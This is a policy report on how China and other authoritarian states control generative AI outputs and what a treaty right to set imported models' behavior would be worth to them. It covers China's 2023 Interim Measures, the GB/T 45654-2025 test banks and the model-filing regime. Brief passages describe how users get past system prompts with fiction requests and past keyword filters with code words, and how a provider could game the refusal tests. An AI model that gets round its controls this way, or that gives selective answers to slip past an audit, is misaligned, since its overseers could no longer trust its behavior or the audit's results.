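# What authoritarian states demand of generative AI outputs, and what a treaty right to set AI behavior would be worth to them

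## What a right to set AI behavior would be

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images or sound on request. The most widely used are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which run on large language models, statistical models that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a passage. People ask chatbots about history, religion and politics, among other subjects. China, Russia and several Gulf monarchies already use law, prior approval, ownership and contracts to tell developers what a chatbot may and must say. An *output rule* is any legal or administrative requirement of this kind.

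Output rules bind companies that a government can fine, license or close, but many of the strongest models belong to companies elsewhere, above all in the United States. A *behavior-setting right*, granted by international agreement, would let a state decide how AI models supplied by others, including these foreign companies, behave toward users on its territory. Researchers who fear the dangers of advanced AI have drafted treaties under which states would stop building the most capable systems. States will want something in return for stopping, and an authoritarian government might accept the right to control what imported models tell its citizens.

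### Which states count as authoritarian

This report calls a state "authoritarian" if Freedom House, an American nonprofit, rates it "Not Free." Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* scores 208 places on political rights and civil liberties, with a top score of 100. A separate index covers internet freedom.

| State | Overall score | Political rights | Civil liberties | Internet freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
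| China | 9 | −2 | 11 | 9 |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | 1 | 8 | 25 |
| Russia | 12 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 5 | 13 | 28 |
| Qatar | 25 | 7 | 18 | not covered |

Freedom House rates all five Not Free. China's political rights score falls below zero because Freedom House deducts points from governments that deliberately change a population's ethnic makeup. For comparison, the United States scores 81 and India 62. The label covers elections, courts and liberties, not AI policy, on which these five governments differ a good deal. A Free country can also write strict rules for chatbots.

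### Four places to control an answer

Suppose someone types, "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?" Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing that month, and the Chinese government suppresses discussion of it. The reply depends on choices people made at four points.

The earliest point at which behavior can be set is the training data. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model predicts text well across a huge collection of documents. If the collection includes eyewitness accounts and newspaper reports of the 1989 killings, the model can describe them. If the developer removes those sources, the model has little to draw on and may make something up, although passing mentions of the event tend to survive in biographies and song lyrics. Older censorship can leave similar gaps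 without any decision by the developer. Where a government has cleared a subject from the web in its own language, the training text in that language contains little about it. Training data is a clumsy control for a single country, because changing it means training again at full cost, and the result is the same for every user in the world.

The developer then shapes how the finished base model answers through further training, called post-training. Staff write sample replies or score the model's own attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. For the Tiananmen question, that might be a full account, a polite refusal, a change of subject or a stock official statement. Most of what the model learned in pre-training stays in the parameters, so another developer can often restore a suppressed answer with more post-training.

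A lighter tool is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator (the company that runs the service) places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. For example, it might instruct the model not to discuss a country's political history and to recommend the national encyclopedia. The system prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and an operator can rewrite it in minutes and use a different one for each country. Users can also get around it fairly easily. A user who asks for a short story about a student in Beijing in 1989 may receive much of what the instruction was meant to withhold.

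Filters are programs separate from the model. One checks the user's question before it reaches the model. If it finds "Tiananmen" next to "1989", it can return a stock reply without running the model. Another checks the answer as the model produces it and can erase it from the screen mid-sentence. Filters built on word lists miss a lot, including "May 35th", a well-known Chinese code for June 4. They also block harmless questions, such as tourists asking when the square opens.

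### Who holds the controls

Whether a government can use these controls depends on where the model comes from. In most cases, a domestic company builds and runs the model, a foreign company runs it on its own computers and rents out access over the internet, or the model is *open-weight*, which means that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters.

| Control | Domestic model | Model rented from abroad | Open-weight model |
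|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Domestic developer | Foreign developer | Original developer; fixed at release |
| Post-training | Domestic developer | Foreign developer, who may let customers add some | Original developer, then anyone with the file |
| Standing instructions | Domestic operator | Foreign developer, plus any local company that resells access | Whoever runs it |
| Filters | Domestic operator | Foreign developer, plus any local reseller | Whoever runs it |

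With a domestic model, firms that must obey the government hold all four controls. With a rented model, the government can put pressure on a local reseller or block the service, but it needs the supplier's consent to change the model itself, and the supplier can end the service at any time. With an open-weight model, the government, or a company acting for it, can do everything that comes after pre-training, and the original developer cannot recall the file. A citizen with a good enough computer has the same freedom and can run the model with no filter. A behavior-setting right could bind companies that run a service, but it could do little about files already in circulation.

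### Giving up the frontier in exchange for benefits

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models. Treaty drafts usually define what a state would give up as a limit on computation, counted in arithmetic operations. An early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), sets a "Moratorium Threshold" that no party may exceed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals of this kind and found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3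 took to train.

Benefit sharing is the usual answer to what states might receive for accepting such a ceiling. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines it as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and wider social gains. States can share the means of development (chips, data, training), access to finished systems, or money. The paper identifies three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. The first is to help poorer countries grow, and the second is for those countries to have technology of their own, so that they do not depend on a few foreign suppliers. The third is geopolitical, since a leading state can offer benefits in return for cooperation, including adherence to safety agreements. The model for this exchange is Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that promoted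 civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain the dangers.

A state that trails in AI faces an expensive race that it will probably lose. If the leader's promise is credible, the trailing state may do better by cutting its own program and taking a share of the gains. Dennis and colleagues note that in formal models of such races, sharing technology can narrow the gap and lead the trailing state to enter a race it would otherwise have skipped. A right to set an AI's answers should carry less of that risk than a gift of chips, because it transfers no capacity to build anything.

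A harder problem is that the benefit may be redundant. If a gain would reach a country through the market anyway, a promise to share it is worth little, and few governments would close a research program for it. Dennis and colleagues point to the free spread of downloadable models. By their account, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and most of the world could use free models close to the frontier. But the market does not supply every country equally, which matters for the five states in the table. In January 2025, China and Russia were both on the lists of countries where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were on none of those lists. A right to set AI behavior is worth only what it adds to the control a government already has through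 its own law, its purchases and the open-weight models it can alter.

Dennis and colleagues also warn that a provider may break its promise, leaving a country that had planned around the benefit worse off than if nobody had offered it. They add that a ban on developing competing models, which is the condition in this bargain, could do lasting harm to a recipient's independence.

Because of that danger, a state asked to abandon a frontier program may hold out for more than benefits. Some concessions, such as money, medical technology or supervised access to a model, leave the balance of strength between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, while others shift it. Giving a state a say in decisions can do either. A host that invites suggestions for testing a new model gives up little as long as it keeps the decision, whereas a host bound by another state's vote is sharing power. The boundary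 is blurry, and a right to set AI behavior does not fall clearly on either side. It would give a government no new strength against the country that supplies the model, but it would give that government more strength over its own population. How secure that gain was would depend on who could take it away.

### Three questions that define the right

The right would have to cover foreign companies' models, since a state needs no treaty to command its own companies. It could apply to one named supplier, every company in the countries that sign, or every model above some level of capability. A right over one supplier's models is worth less if people can still easily use a rival's uncensored chatbot.

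Under the definition above, the right covers users on the state's territory. In practice a supplier would have to guess a user's location from an internet address or a phone number, and a user can disguise an address with a virtual private network (VPN). The right does not cover citizens abroad or foreigners who ask about the country from outside it. A government that wanted ChatGPT to describe its ruling family respectfully to readers in London would be asking for a much broader right, and suppliers' home governments would have far stronger reasons to refuse it.

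A supplier can revoke a right granted by contract, and if the right depends on a license, the supplier's government can revoke it too. A treaty right should be harder to revoke, but states leave treaties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found that none names conditions that would end the whole agreement. They mostly set out what happens when one state wants to leave. For a treaty limiting AI, Finke recommends allowing exit on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, partly to protect sovereignty and partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. Finke also assumes that the great powers would have little to lose from a breach except their reputation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following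 AI* lists the continued enforcement of benefit-sharing terms among the hurdles for any such agreement.

The state would be more exposed than the supplier. A supplier can stop applying a government's instructions in an afternoon, but a state that has closed its frontier program needs a data center, chips and a research staff before it can train a replacement model, and the staff may have left the country years earlier.

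These questions also distinguish the right from three things that governments already do. China regulates the output of public chatbots through domestic rules, which it imposes on firms within its reach without anyone's permission. Blocking a foreign service needs no permission either, but it controls only whether people can use the service, not how the service answers. Buying customization, as with the ChatGPT tailored for the United Arab Emirates, comes closest, since a foreign company's model behaves differently for a particular country. But the company decides what it is willing to sell, and the arrangement lasts only as long as the contract.

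### What the published drafts offer

None of the fifteen articles in MIRI's draft gives states a right to set AI behavior. Scher and colleagues instead encourage states to join by allowing only those that do to make, buy and run AI chips, under supervision. Article XIII runs counter to a behavior-setting right, since it gives parties no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The omission makes sense given the draft's purpose, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes as a stable and verifiable reduction in the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. Chatbots' political answers have little to do with that purpose.

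The draft also treats the five states differently. China would sit with the United States on the Executive Council and could veto the technical body's decisions, so it would help set the terms. Russia and the Gulf states would be ordinary parties unless the council expanded. Any of the five that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and then surrender or disable its large chip clusters. If negotiators added a right to set AI behavior, a government that withdrew because suppliers had stopped honoring that right would also lose the use of those clusters.

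*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, comes closer to the bargain. It sketches a joint project of nine democracies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Countries outside the project that stop training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to its models, trade in AI products, a share of the equity and a commitment that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would not get control over the models' answers. Setting the fundamentals of the project's "model spec", the document that describes how a model should behave, would require a two-thirds vote weighted by equity and the support of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity. All countries in good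 standing would share 10 percent, half divided equally and half by population, which would give Russia roughly 0.1 percent. Even if those shares carried votes, Russia's would be too small to set the models' behavior.

In their literature review, Scholefield and colleagues list the incentives researchers have proposed for signatories: a joint research laboratory, shared resources and technology, and trade privileges for states that comply. The list does not include a say over model behavior.

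Under MIRI's draft, a government could still retune an open-weight model's political answers without a treaty right to set AI behavior. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using open-weight models already released, so they limit only large modifications, and training runs below 10²² operations need no approval. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). Retuning a 70-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens of approved answers would therefore take 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than one two-thousandth of the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that could stay unmonitored, would reach 10²² operations in about a week. At that rate, the retuning would take under five minutes. Preparing the approved answers would take much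 longer, but the government would need no consent from the treaty's inspectors or the company that made the model.

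## What China's rules forbid and require a model to say

China's main rules on AI outputs are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect on August 15. They are broadly worded, but a national standard that took effect in November 2025 turns them into tests with pass marks.

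### Which services the rules cover

Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They also apply to a developer that rents out its model through a programming interface so that other firms can build on it. In AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an unofficial English copy from an online archive of AI laws, Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and cultural bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a model that discusses the killings of June 1989 without breaking these rules. A bank can use that model to draft internal memos, but the Measures apply if it puts the model in an app for customers.

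The Measures apply to services offered to users in China, wherever the company is based. They cover an American chatbot that people in Shanghai can use, but not a Chinese company's chatbot for users in Brazil. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, read Article 2 this way, but they expect the regulator, the CAC, to deal with foreign services by technical means. Article 20 lets the CAC call on other agencies to do this, which in practice means blocking. Several foreign companies had already shut out mainland users by asking for foreign phone numbers or international credit cards, and some users got around this by buying accounts registered abroad. China thus claims authority over foreign models' answers but can enforce it mostly by blocking, and a treaty right to set AI behavior would fill that gap.

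### The five items of Article 4

Article 4 applies to the people who use a service as well as the company that provides it. In paraphrase, its five items are:

1. Uphold core socialist values, and do not generate content that laws or regulations prohibit. The examples are inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the national image; inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability; promoting terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination; violence and obscenity; and false and harmful information.
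2. Take effective measures against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health when designing algorithms, choosing training data, building models and running services.
3. Respect intellectual property and business ethics, keep trade secrets, and do not use algorithms, data or platforms to build monopolies or compete unfairly.
4. Respect other people's lawful rights. Do not endanger their physical or mental health or infringe their privacy, reputation, honor, likeness or personal information.
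5. Take effective measures to make services more transparent and generated content more accurate and reliable.

Item 1 uses the phrase *bude shengcheng*, "must not generate," for the banned content in a copy of the Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024). AGORA's English wording omits this verb. Items 2 and 5 require only "effective measures," so a company that has worked seriously to prevent biased answers can argue that it complied even if its chatbot gives one. But under the wording of item 1, a single answer that incites separatism is a violation, however careful the company was.

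Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of online content, and Sun and Zeng conclude that a service agreement cannot shift all of that responsibility to users. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report the matter to the authorities.

### "Core socialist values" as a legal term

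The Communist Party lists twelve "core socialist values." Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law are for society; patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship are for individuals. NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018) traces the list to Hu Jintao's report to the Party congress of 2012. The Party wrote the values into its own constitution in 2017, and in March 2018 the legislature added a clause to the state constitution under which the state "champions core socialist values." Two months later the Party's Central Committee announced a plan to work them into all legislation within five to ten years.

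This list alone would not be enough for a developer to train a compliant model. Someone could defend an essay favoring multiparty elections as an expression of democracy and freedom, which are both on the list. Neither the constitutional clause nor the Interim Measures defines the values, so their legal meaning has to come from elsewhere. Judges have the same difficulty. In cases that involve the values, China's highest court tells them to look first to a law or judicial interpretation and to the legislature's intent, according to the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor.

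Item 1 of Article 4 opens with the phrase "core socialist values", and the prohibitions that follow give the phrase most of its practical meaning. In the national standard, the phrase is the heading over eight kinds of prohibited material. These include content that harms the national image, but none covers a chatbot's failure to show dedication or friendship, which are two of the core socialist values.

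### What changed after the April 2023 draft

The CAC published a draft of the Measures on April 11, 2023, and took comments until May 10. The comparison below uses Huang, Toner and colleagues' (2023) translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, and AGORA's copy of the final text.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
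|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | Generated content must "reflect" them | Providers and users must "uphold" them |
| Accuracy | Content must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve accuracy |
| Falsehood | No false information | No false and harmful information |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is truthful, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve these qualities |
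| After a banned answer | Filter it and retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
| Research and development | No exemption | Exempt if there is no service to the mainland public |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such article |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious or uncorrected violations that other laws do not cover | No fines of the Measures' own |

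Read literally, the draft would have required every output, even a recipe, to reflect core socialist values. Its accuracy rule was even harder to meet, because language models sometimes generate false statements and no developer knows how to prevent this completely. Sun and Zeng describe the change as a move from judging providers by results to judging them by conduct. They think comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes linked to the government, probably influenced the revisions. The final text also added articles on promoting innovation, one of which commits the state to "tolerant and cautious" regulation.

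The agencies relaxed technical duties that companies could not have met, but they kept their political demands and in some respects widened them. They dropped the draft's ban on content that might upset economic or social order, and added bans on content that harms national security and interests, the national image or social stability. The ban on harming the national image can be interpreted especially broadly, since even an accurate account of a food safety scandal might violate it.

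### How the standard turns the phrase into a test

The standard is GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, available in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Two government standards bodies issued the text in April 2025. Its drafters include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, several universities, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The catalogue entry *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) classes the standard as recommended, not mandatory. But it supports filing, the approval a provider needs before offering its own model to the public, so a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk.

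The standard sorts the risks in training data and generated content into 31 types.

| Group | Types | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and threats to unity or stability; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; other content prohibited by law |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
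| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Health, likeness, reputation, honor, privacy, personal information, other |
| Sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, or content that cannot help the user, in fields such as medicine and finance |

Control starts with training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a published dataset, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider may not collect from that source. That term covers the first four groups in the table, or 29 of the 31 types. After collection, the provider samples the material again and applies the same limit.

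Suppose a foreign news site has 100,000 pages of similar length and 6,000 of them contain banned material. The developer must exclude the whole site, including the 94,000 pages without banned material. If only 4,000 pages contain it, the developer may use the site but must still filter it. An assessor then checks by hand at least 4,000 items of each kind of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. An automated check of at least a tenth of the data must find at least 98 percent clean. Developers that use foreign data must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard sets no ratio. CSET's translator notes that "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

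The standard also calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly. Each of the eight types under core socialist values needs at least 200 keywords, and each of the nine types of discrimination needs at least 100. These minimums total 2,500, so a provider can choose which topics the remaining 7,500 cover. Keywords help providers screen training data and what users type. For a model that runs on a phone or other device, the provider must include a module that checks answers against a keyword library or by similar means, and must update the library when the device goes online.

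To test the finished model, the assessor needs three sets of questions and has to update them at least monthly:

- At least 2,000 questions that test for banned content in the answers. They cover all 31 risk types, with at least 50 questions for each type under core socialist values and discrimination and at least 20 for each of the rest.
- At least 500 questions that the model must refuse. They cover the 17 types under core socialist values and discrimination, with at least 20 questions for each.
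- At least 500 questions that the model must answer. They include at least 20 on each of 13 subjects, among them China's political system and history.

The standard sets the size and coverage of these banks but not the individual questions. The pass marks apply to random samples from each bank.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned content in answers | 1,000 | At least 90 percent clean | 900 clean answers |
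| Questions the model must refuse | 300 | At least 95 percent refused | 285 refusals |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 | At most 5 percent refused | No more than 15 refusals |

A model has to pass all three. The assessor runs the first test once by hand and once with automated tools, and the model needs 90 percent both times.

The standard counts what the model itself produces, before any further processing, so a filter that erases bad answers afterward does not help with that 90 percent. This pushes the provider toward post-training. One method the standard suggests is fine-tuning the model on examples that staff have labeled for safety, with at least one reviewer approving every example.

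A model can meet the 90 percent threshold while giving many banned answers on core socialist values. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum of 50 for each type, the eight types under core socialist values account for 400, or one in five, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. If all its other answers were acceptable, a model could give banned answers to half of those 200 and still pass. The must-refuse test is much stricter. Even if a model passes, Article 4 still prohibits the banned answers, and a provider that finds one has to remove it and correct the model.

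### Why a model that refuses all political questions fails

A cautious company might train its model to refuse anything that touches on politics. The model would do well on the first test, since a refusal normally contains no banned content, and it would refuse the political questions it is required to refuse. But it would fail the test of questions it must answer, because it would refuse any that touch on politics.

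Those questions cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, meaning people the state honors for dying in its cause. The other four subjects are gender, age, occupation and health. If the political system, beliefs, national image, ethnic groups, history and martyrs count as political, a bank of 500 questions with the minimum of 20 on each of those six subjects would contain 120 political questions, or 24 percent. A random sample of 300 would include about 72 of them, so a model that refused them all would have almost five times the 15 refusals allowed.

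The test is better at detecting blanket refusal than refusal on one chosen subject, so a provider could still find ways around it. If the model refused only the 20 questions about the political system, about 12 would turn up in the sample and the model would probably pass. A larger bank would also dilute the political questions. The same 120 would make up only 5 percent of 2,400 questions, so a model that refused them all would be right around the limit.

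The standard's general rule is that a model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal and unhealthy content, and should answer all others. Under this rule, a model clearly should refuse to write a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the Communist Party and should answer a question about how the National People's Congress passes a law. A neutral question about June 1989 is harder to classify, and the developer has to judge whether it is an attempt to draw out banned content.

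A model must answer questions about China's political system, but its answers must avoid prohibited content, such as incitement to subversion or harm to the national image. Providers must also work to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception." The standard does not say whose perception counts as mainstream. This may not matter much in physics, but it gives officials plenty of room to object to answers about the Cultural Revolution.

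The government therefore wants models to give acceptable answers to some questions as well as refuse others. It does not require praise. Article 5 of the Measures encourages "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content but does not mandate it, and a dry account of institutions and dates could pass every test. Acceptable answers still take much more work than refusals, for which a word filter may be enough. To answer hundreds of different questions about Chinese history within the rules, a company needs sample answers, more post-training, and people who know what officials will accept. A treaty that let a government block subjects on foreign chatbots, but not influence the answers, would give China less than it already demands from its own companies.

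### Political demands and ordinary ones

Much of this would look familiar to a regulator in a democracy. Of the 31 types, 23 concern discrimination, business conduct, individual rights or reliability in sensitive services. European data protection law covers personal information, and most countries have laws on copyright and defamation. The official explanation of the Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, also names false information, violations of personal information rights, data security and bias, which worry other governments too.

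Three of the eight types of content listed under core socialist values have counterparts in many democracies, which restrict terrorist propaganda, incitement to ethnic hatred and some violent or sexual material, although they draw the lines differently. Three other types, which mainly protect the state and the Party's rule, cover subversion of state power and the socialist system; harm to national security, interests and image; and separatism or threats to unity and stability. Democracies also punish people who plot to overthrow the government by force, but the Chinese wording does not require violence, so it can cover a peaceful argument for Taiwan's independence or for an end to one-party rule. The last two types, false and harmful information and other illegal content, could be political or ordinary depending on what officials include in them.

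The standard is stricter about some of the 31 types than others. Each type under core socialist values needs at least 200 keywords and 50 test questions, while privacy and copyright need 20 test questions and no keywords. The must-refuse bank is only required to cover core socialist values and discrimination.

In a negotiation over foreign models, the ordinary items should cause less trouble, because a supplier already has to respect privacy and copyright at home. But to satisfy the three types that protect the state, an American company would have to train or instruct its model to withhold lawful political opinions from users in China, or to answer in terms that Chinese officials accept.

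### New rules in 2026

The standard was still in its April 2025 version in May 2026, the date of CSET's translation. The main new content rules of 2026 concern chatbots that act as companions. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that the CAC and four other authorities adopted interim measures for "humanised interactive services" on April 10, effective July 15. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures cover services that imitate human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. They combine content requirements with safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for children and elderly users.

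Article 8 of the new measures contains the content prohibitions. Xinhua's *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services* (2025) reports that the draft barred providers and users from generating or spreading content that endangers national security, damages national honor and interests, or disrupts ethnic unity. Under that wording, a virtual girlfriend would have to obey much the same political restrictions as a general chatbot.

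The companion rules supplement the 2023 Measures. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a September report from the state news agency, still lists the Measures as part of the current framework. It also mentions labeling rules, in force since September 2025, that require visible or embedded identifiers on AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

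## How China approves and polices models

China enforces its output rules mainly by testing chatbots before the public can use them. The procedure is in practice an approval, though its Chinese name, *bei'an*, is usually translated as "filing". Officials question the model themselves, and a company that fails cannot lawfully launch.

### Who has to apply

Article 17 of the Interim Measures applies to generative AI services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilization capability." The CAC had already used these terms in 2018 for forums, chat groups, live streams and other services through which people can air opinions or organize others to act. Officials now apply them to nearly every generative AI service the public can use, although a conversation between one person and a machine fits the 2018 description poorly.

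*What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) lists translation tools, coding assistants, customer-support bots and AI functions in cars among the products that may need approval. Sabio writes for AppInChina, which sells help with filing and so gains from a broad reading of the rules, but the public register supports that reading. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analyzed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and found a civil engineering model from Tongji University, five medical assistants at public hospitals and seven customer-service assistants at state-controlled banks.

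Article 17 requires these providers to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing. It does not mention model filing. The CAC developed that procedure to implement the article, along with a lighter one, registration, for companies building on a model that someone else has already filed.

### Filing and registration

Which procedure applies depends mostly on who controls the model. Sabio describes the usual routes as follows.

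| What the company does | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Trains its own model | Filing |
| Fine-tunes another developer's model | Filing |
| Runs an open-weight model on its own servers | Filing |
| Connects an app to a filed model without changing the model | Registration |
| Connects an app to a foreign model that has no Chinese filing | Registration generally unavailable |
| Uses a model only among its own staff | Generally neither |

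Suppose a travel company wants a trip-planning chatbot. If it rents access to Alibaba's Qwen and adds standing instructions about hotels, it registers the app with the local CAC office. If it instead downloads Qwen and fine-tunes it on old customer conversations, it has to file the result as a new model with the national CAC. The distinction makes sense because fine-tuning can undo the refusals that Qwen showed in its own review.

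The third row of the table is less settled than it looks. Qian counts both apps that call a filed model and unmodified open-weight models on a company's own servers as deployments. Requirements also vary by province, and Sabio advises companies to consult the local office before choosing a route.

### From application to approval

Many providers need both a model filing and an algorithm filing, which is known as "double filing." *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) traces the algorithm filing to rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, and rules on synthetic text, voices and images, in force since January 2023. The algorithm filing covers the algorithm that generates the content and how the company manages its risks, while the model filing covers the training data, the answers and the safeguards around the service.

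For the model filing, the company first runs the national standard's tests itself and writes up the results. It also describes the model's architecture, names any foundation model it started from, and reports the sources, languages and size of its training data. Officials may want to see the licenses and contracts for that data.

The company applies to the CAC office in its home province. It must supply working test accounts, open every relevant function to the officials and have a technician ready to answer questions. Sabio notes that applications often stall because the product does not match the paperwork. For example, the assessment may describe a filter that officials find missing or useless.

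Ryan McMorrow and Tina Hu described the testing in a Financial Times article of July 17, 2024, which Victor Mair quotes at length in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. People involved in the process told them that the CAC had made ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and other companies take part. Officials asked each model batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a special CAC team came to the office and did the audit in the conference room. The company failed its first test and got no clear explanation. Its staff asked other companies for advice, guessed at what was wrong and adjusted the model. The company passed the second time, but the process took months.

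Engineers also told the newspaper that meeting the rules was harder because most language models learn from English text, according to Davies, in *Communist AI?*

These accounts come largely from unnamed sources and predate the current standard. But companies still cannot look up the questions in advance, and a company that does not know why it failed has good reason to suppress more than the rules require.

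Qian puts the usual wait at two to five months for a new model and two to three months for an app that uses an existing one. There is no guaranteed national processing time. Beijing reported in February 2026 that it had cut its average to two months with one-on-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

Local governments that screen models for political content also want companies to pass, because they compete to host them. Qian found that dozens of cities pay a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Some companies may file partly for the money, so the number of filings is a poor measure of innovation.

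A model that passes receives a filing number, and a registered app receives a launch number. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a November 20 notice, reminds providers to display the model's name and the number prominently in the product or on its details page, so anyone can check whether a chatbot has approval.

### How many services have passed

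The register has grown quickly. The 2025 figures below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the February 2026 figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The June totals come from Sabio, and the latest from the CAC's November notice.

| Date | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
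|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 28, 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Providers completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Registrations sped up even more, rising by 117 in the four months to the end of June and by 357 in the next four.

These totals leave out most new versions of a model. Qian found that the register tracks families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry, "DeepSeek." Providers are supposed to reassess a model after a major update and report changes to the information they filed. But the CAC's November notice records only one such change in two months, across more than a thousand services. The version that officials tested may be several releases older than the one people use. Between reviews, the government relies on companies to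 keep testing their own models, under threat of punishment if they don't.

### Penalties and campaigns

Article 21 of the Measures leaves most penalties to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn a provider, criticize it publicly or order it to fix the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the violation is serious, officials can suspend the service. In practice, according to Sabio, officials also summon companies for interviews and remove their apps or websites. For a large company, a suspension could easily cost more than a fine.

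The CAC also runs periodic campaigns. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the abuse of AI, and that June it said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase.

A larger campaign began in April 2026. The law firm Merits & Tree summarizes the CAC's first-phase results in the July 2026 issue of its monthly *人工智能月刊*. Officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, and more than 26,000 accounts. They removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content and nine open-source datasets. The campaign targeted providers that had not filed or registered, weak content filters, missing labels, and "data poisoning," in which someone plants material in training data to distort a model's answers.

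The 14,000 products far outnumber the 1,586 filings and registrations recorded by the end of June. Most of the products were probably small apps and agents that had never gone through either procedure. The campaign may also help explain why registrations rose so fast afterward, especially as Huawei's app store began checking AI apps for filings and labels. Such checks allow an app store to block an unapproved chatbot without examining its answers.

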